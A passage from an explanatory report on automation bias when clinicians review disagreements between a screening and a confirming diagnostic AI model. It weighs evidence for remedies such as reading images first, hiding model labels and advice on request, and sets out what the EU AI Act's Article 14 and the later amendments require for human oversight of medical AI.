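| Accepts the screening model's positive result in 30% of disagreements | 95 | 610 |

Clinicians who follow the screening model find about one more patient but raise more than 500 additional false alarms, which the clinic would notice quickly. Clinicians who follow the confirming model miss about three more patients and make slightly fewer referrals, so the clinic might not notice. A clinic that watches only for over-reliance on the black box could overlook over-reliance on the confirming model, which leaves patients undiagnosed.

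### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

A common proposal is for clinicians to form their own opinion before they see the AI's. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, by Conti, Capetti and colleagues, describes how MASAI, a large Swedish trial, did this. Radiologists first read each mammogram without the AI's marks, then looked again with any marks visible. They found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 in ordinary double reading, and the reading workload fell by almost half.

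This shows that reading first can work in a large programme, but not that the order caused the good results. The comparison group had no AI, and the AI also decided which mammograms needed a second radiologist. To test the effect of order, a study would need to give everyone the same AI and vary only when they saw its output.

Reading each image before seeing the marks could also use up much of the time a two-model design is meant to save. At 10 seconds per marked area, reviewers would need about five hours to check the 1,836 disagreements in the serial example. If they must first read the whole image without marks, at a minute each, they would need about 31 hours.

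Hiding which model gave which answer has less support. In the French study, hiding whether the first reader was AI or human was associated with fewer corrections. The film-review experiments found no effect from the stated source of the second opinion, but participants always knew which answer came from the main AI. None of these experiments hid which of two real models gave which answer.

Hiding the labels that show which model produced each result would be difficult in a serial design. When the models disagree, the positive result always comes from the screening model, so a reviewer who knows the design can identify both. Showing the confirming model's reasons would also identify it. In a parallel design, the clinic could hide the labels, but only if it also hid those reasons, which are why it chose an interpretable model.

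The evidence about giving advice only on request comes from the third film-review experiment, which had 336 participants. In two of the three groups, participants could press a button to see another person's judgment. Across everyone in those groups, having the button increased under-reliance and did not significantly reduce over-reliance or change accuracy.

The more hopeful result comes from a small part of the data. About a third of participants with the button used it at least once. Lu and colleagues matched similar people without the button to 31 of these users, whose advisers usually agreed with the AI. Those who asked for advice followed 47% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 61% for their matches, and their under-reliance did not rise significantly. Their accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for their matches, a difference that could be due to chance. Among 44 people whose advisers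 usually disagreed with the AI, under-reliance rose as well.

People who ask for advice may differ from others in ways that matching can't remove, so this result justifies another experiment, but not a clinical rule. Participants were also only slightly more likely to ask when the AI was wrong. A clinician who asked for a second opinion only when in doubt would probably miss cases where the AI was confidently wrong and its answer looked plausible.

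A clinic could also tell reviewers only that the system has deferred a case, without showing either model's result. Reviewers would have no answer to copy, but they would also lose the marks that make quick review possible. They could still guess the likely answer from the notice itself. In the parallel worked example, only about 17 of 2,472 disagreements involve someone with the disease, so reviewers would soon learn that patients in deferred cases almost never have it.

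The clinic could weaken that clue by mixing in cases on which the models agree. If it added the 241 agreed positives in the serial example to the 1,836 disagreements, the share of reviewed people who have the disease would rise from 0.8% to 4.7%. Reviewers could then read some cases with the models' results hidden and others with them visible. Comparing the two sets of readings would show directly whether agreement makes reviewers accept false alarms that both models raise. The clinic could keep the agreed referrals in place during the test in case a reviewer wrongly clears a patient.

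### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act mentions automation bias by name. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to supply high-risk AI systems in a way that lets the people overseeing them "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the output. Overseers must also be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and override or disregard it.

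The duty concerns awareness of the bias. The article does not require a provider to show that reviewers resist the bias or to use a second model. In one area, remote biometric identification, it requires at least two people to confirm a result separately, with some exceptions. It has no such rule for medical diagnosis.

These requirements do not yet apply to medical devices because a 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives 2 August 2028 as the date for high-risk AI in regulated products. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists medical devices among those products. It adds that high-risk systems on the market by that date will generally fall under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though a separate rule covers systems intended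 for public authorities.

The rules for medical AI may change again before that date. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, a European Commission proposal from December 2025 would make medical-device law the main framework for such systems. On 3 December 2026, the European Parliament's health committee backed removing AI requirements that duplicate device law, according to caleaeuropeana.ro's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. The committee, whose position is not yet law, also wants health institutions to have rules for human oversight of high-risk devices.

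*Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act, by focusing on providers, does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A two-model system illustrates the problem. If a hospital combines one company's screening model with another's confirming model, each company can report its own model's accuracy, but neither can tell reviewers how often the two models make the same mistake unless somebody tests them together. Reviewers would need that figure to know how much to trust agreement between the models.
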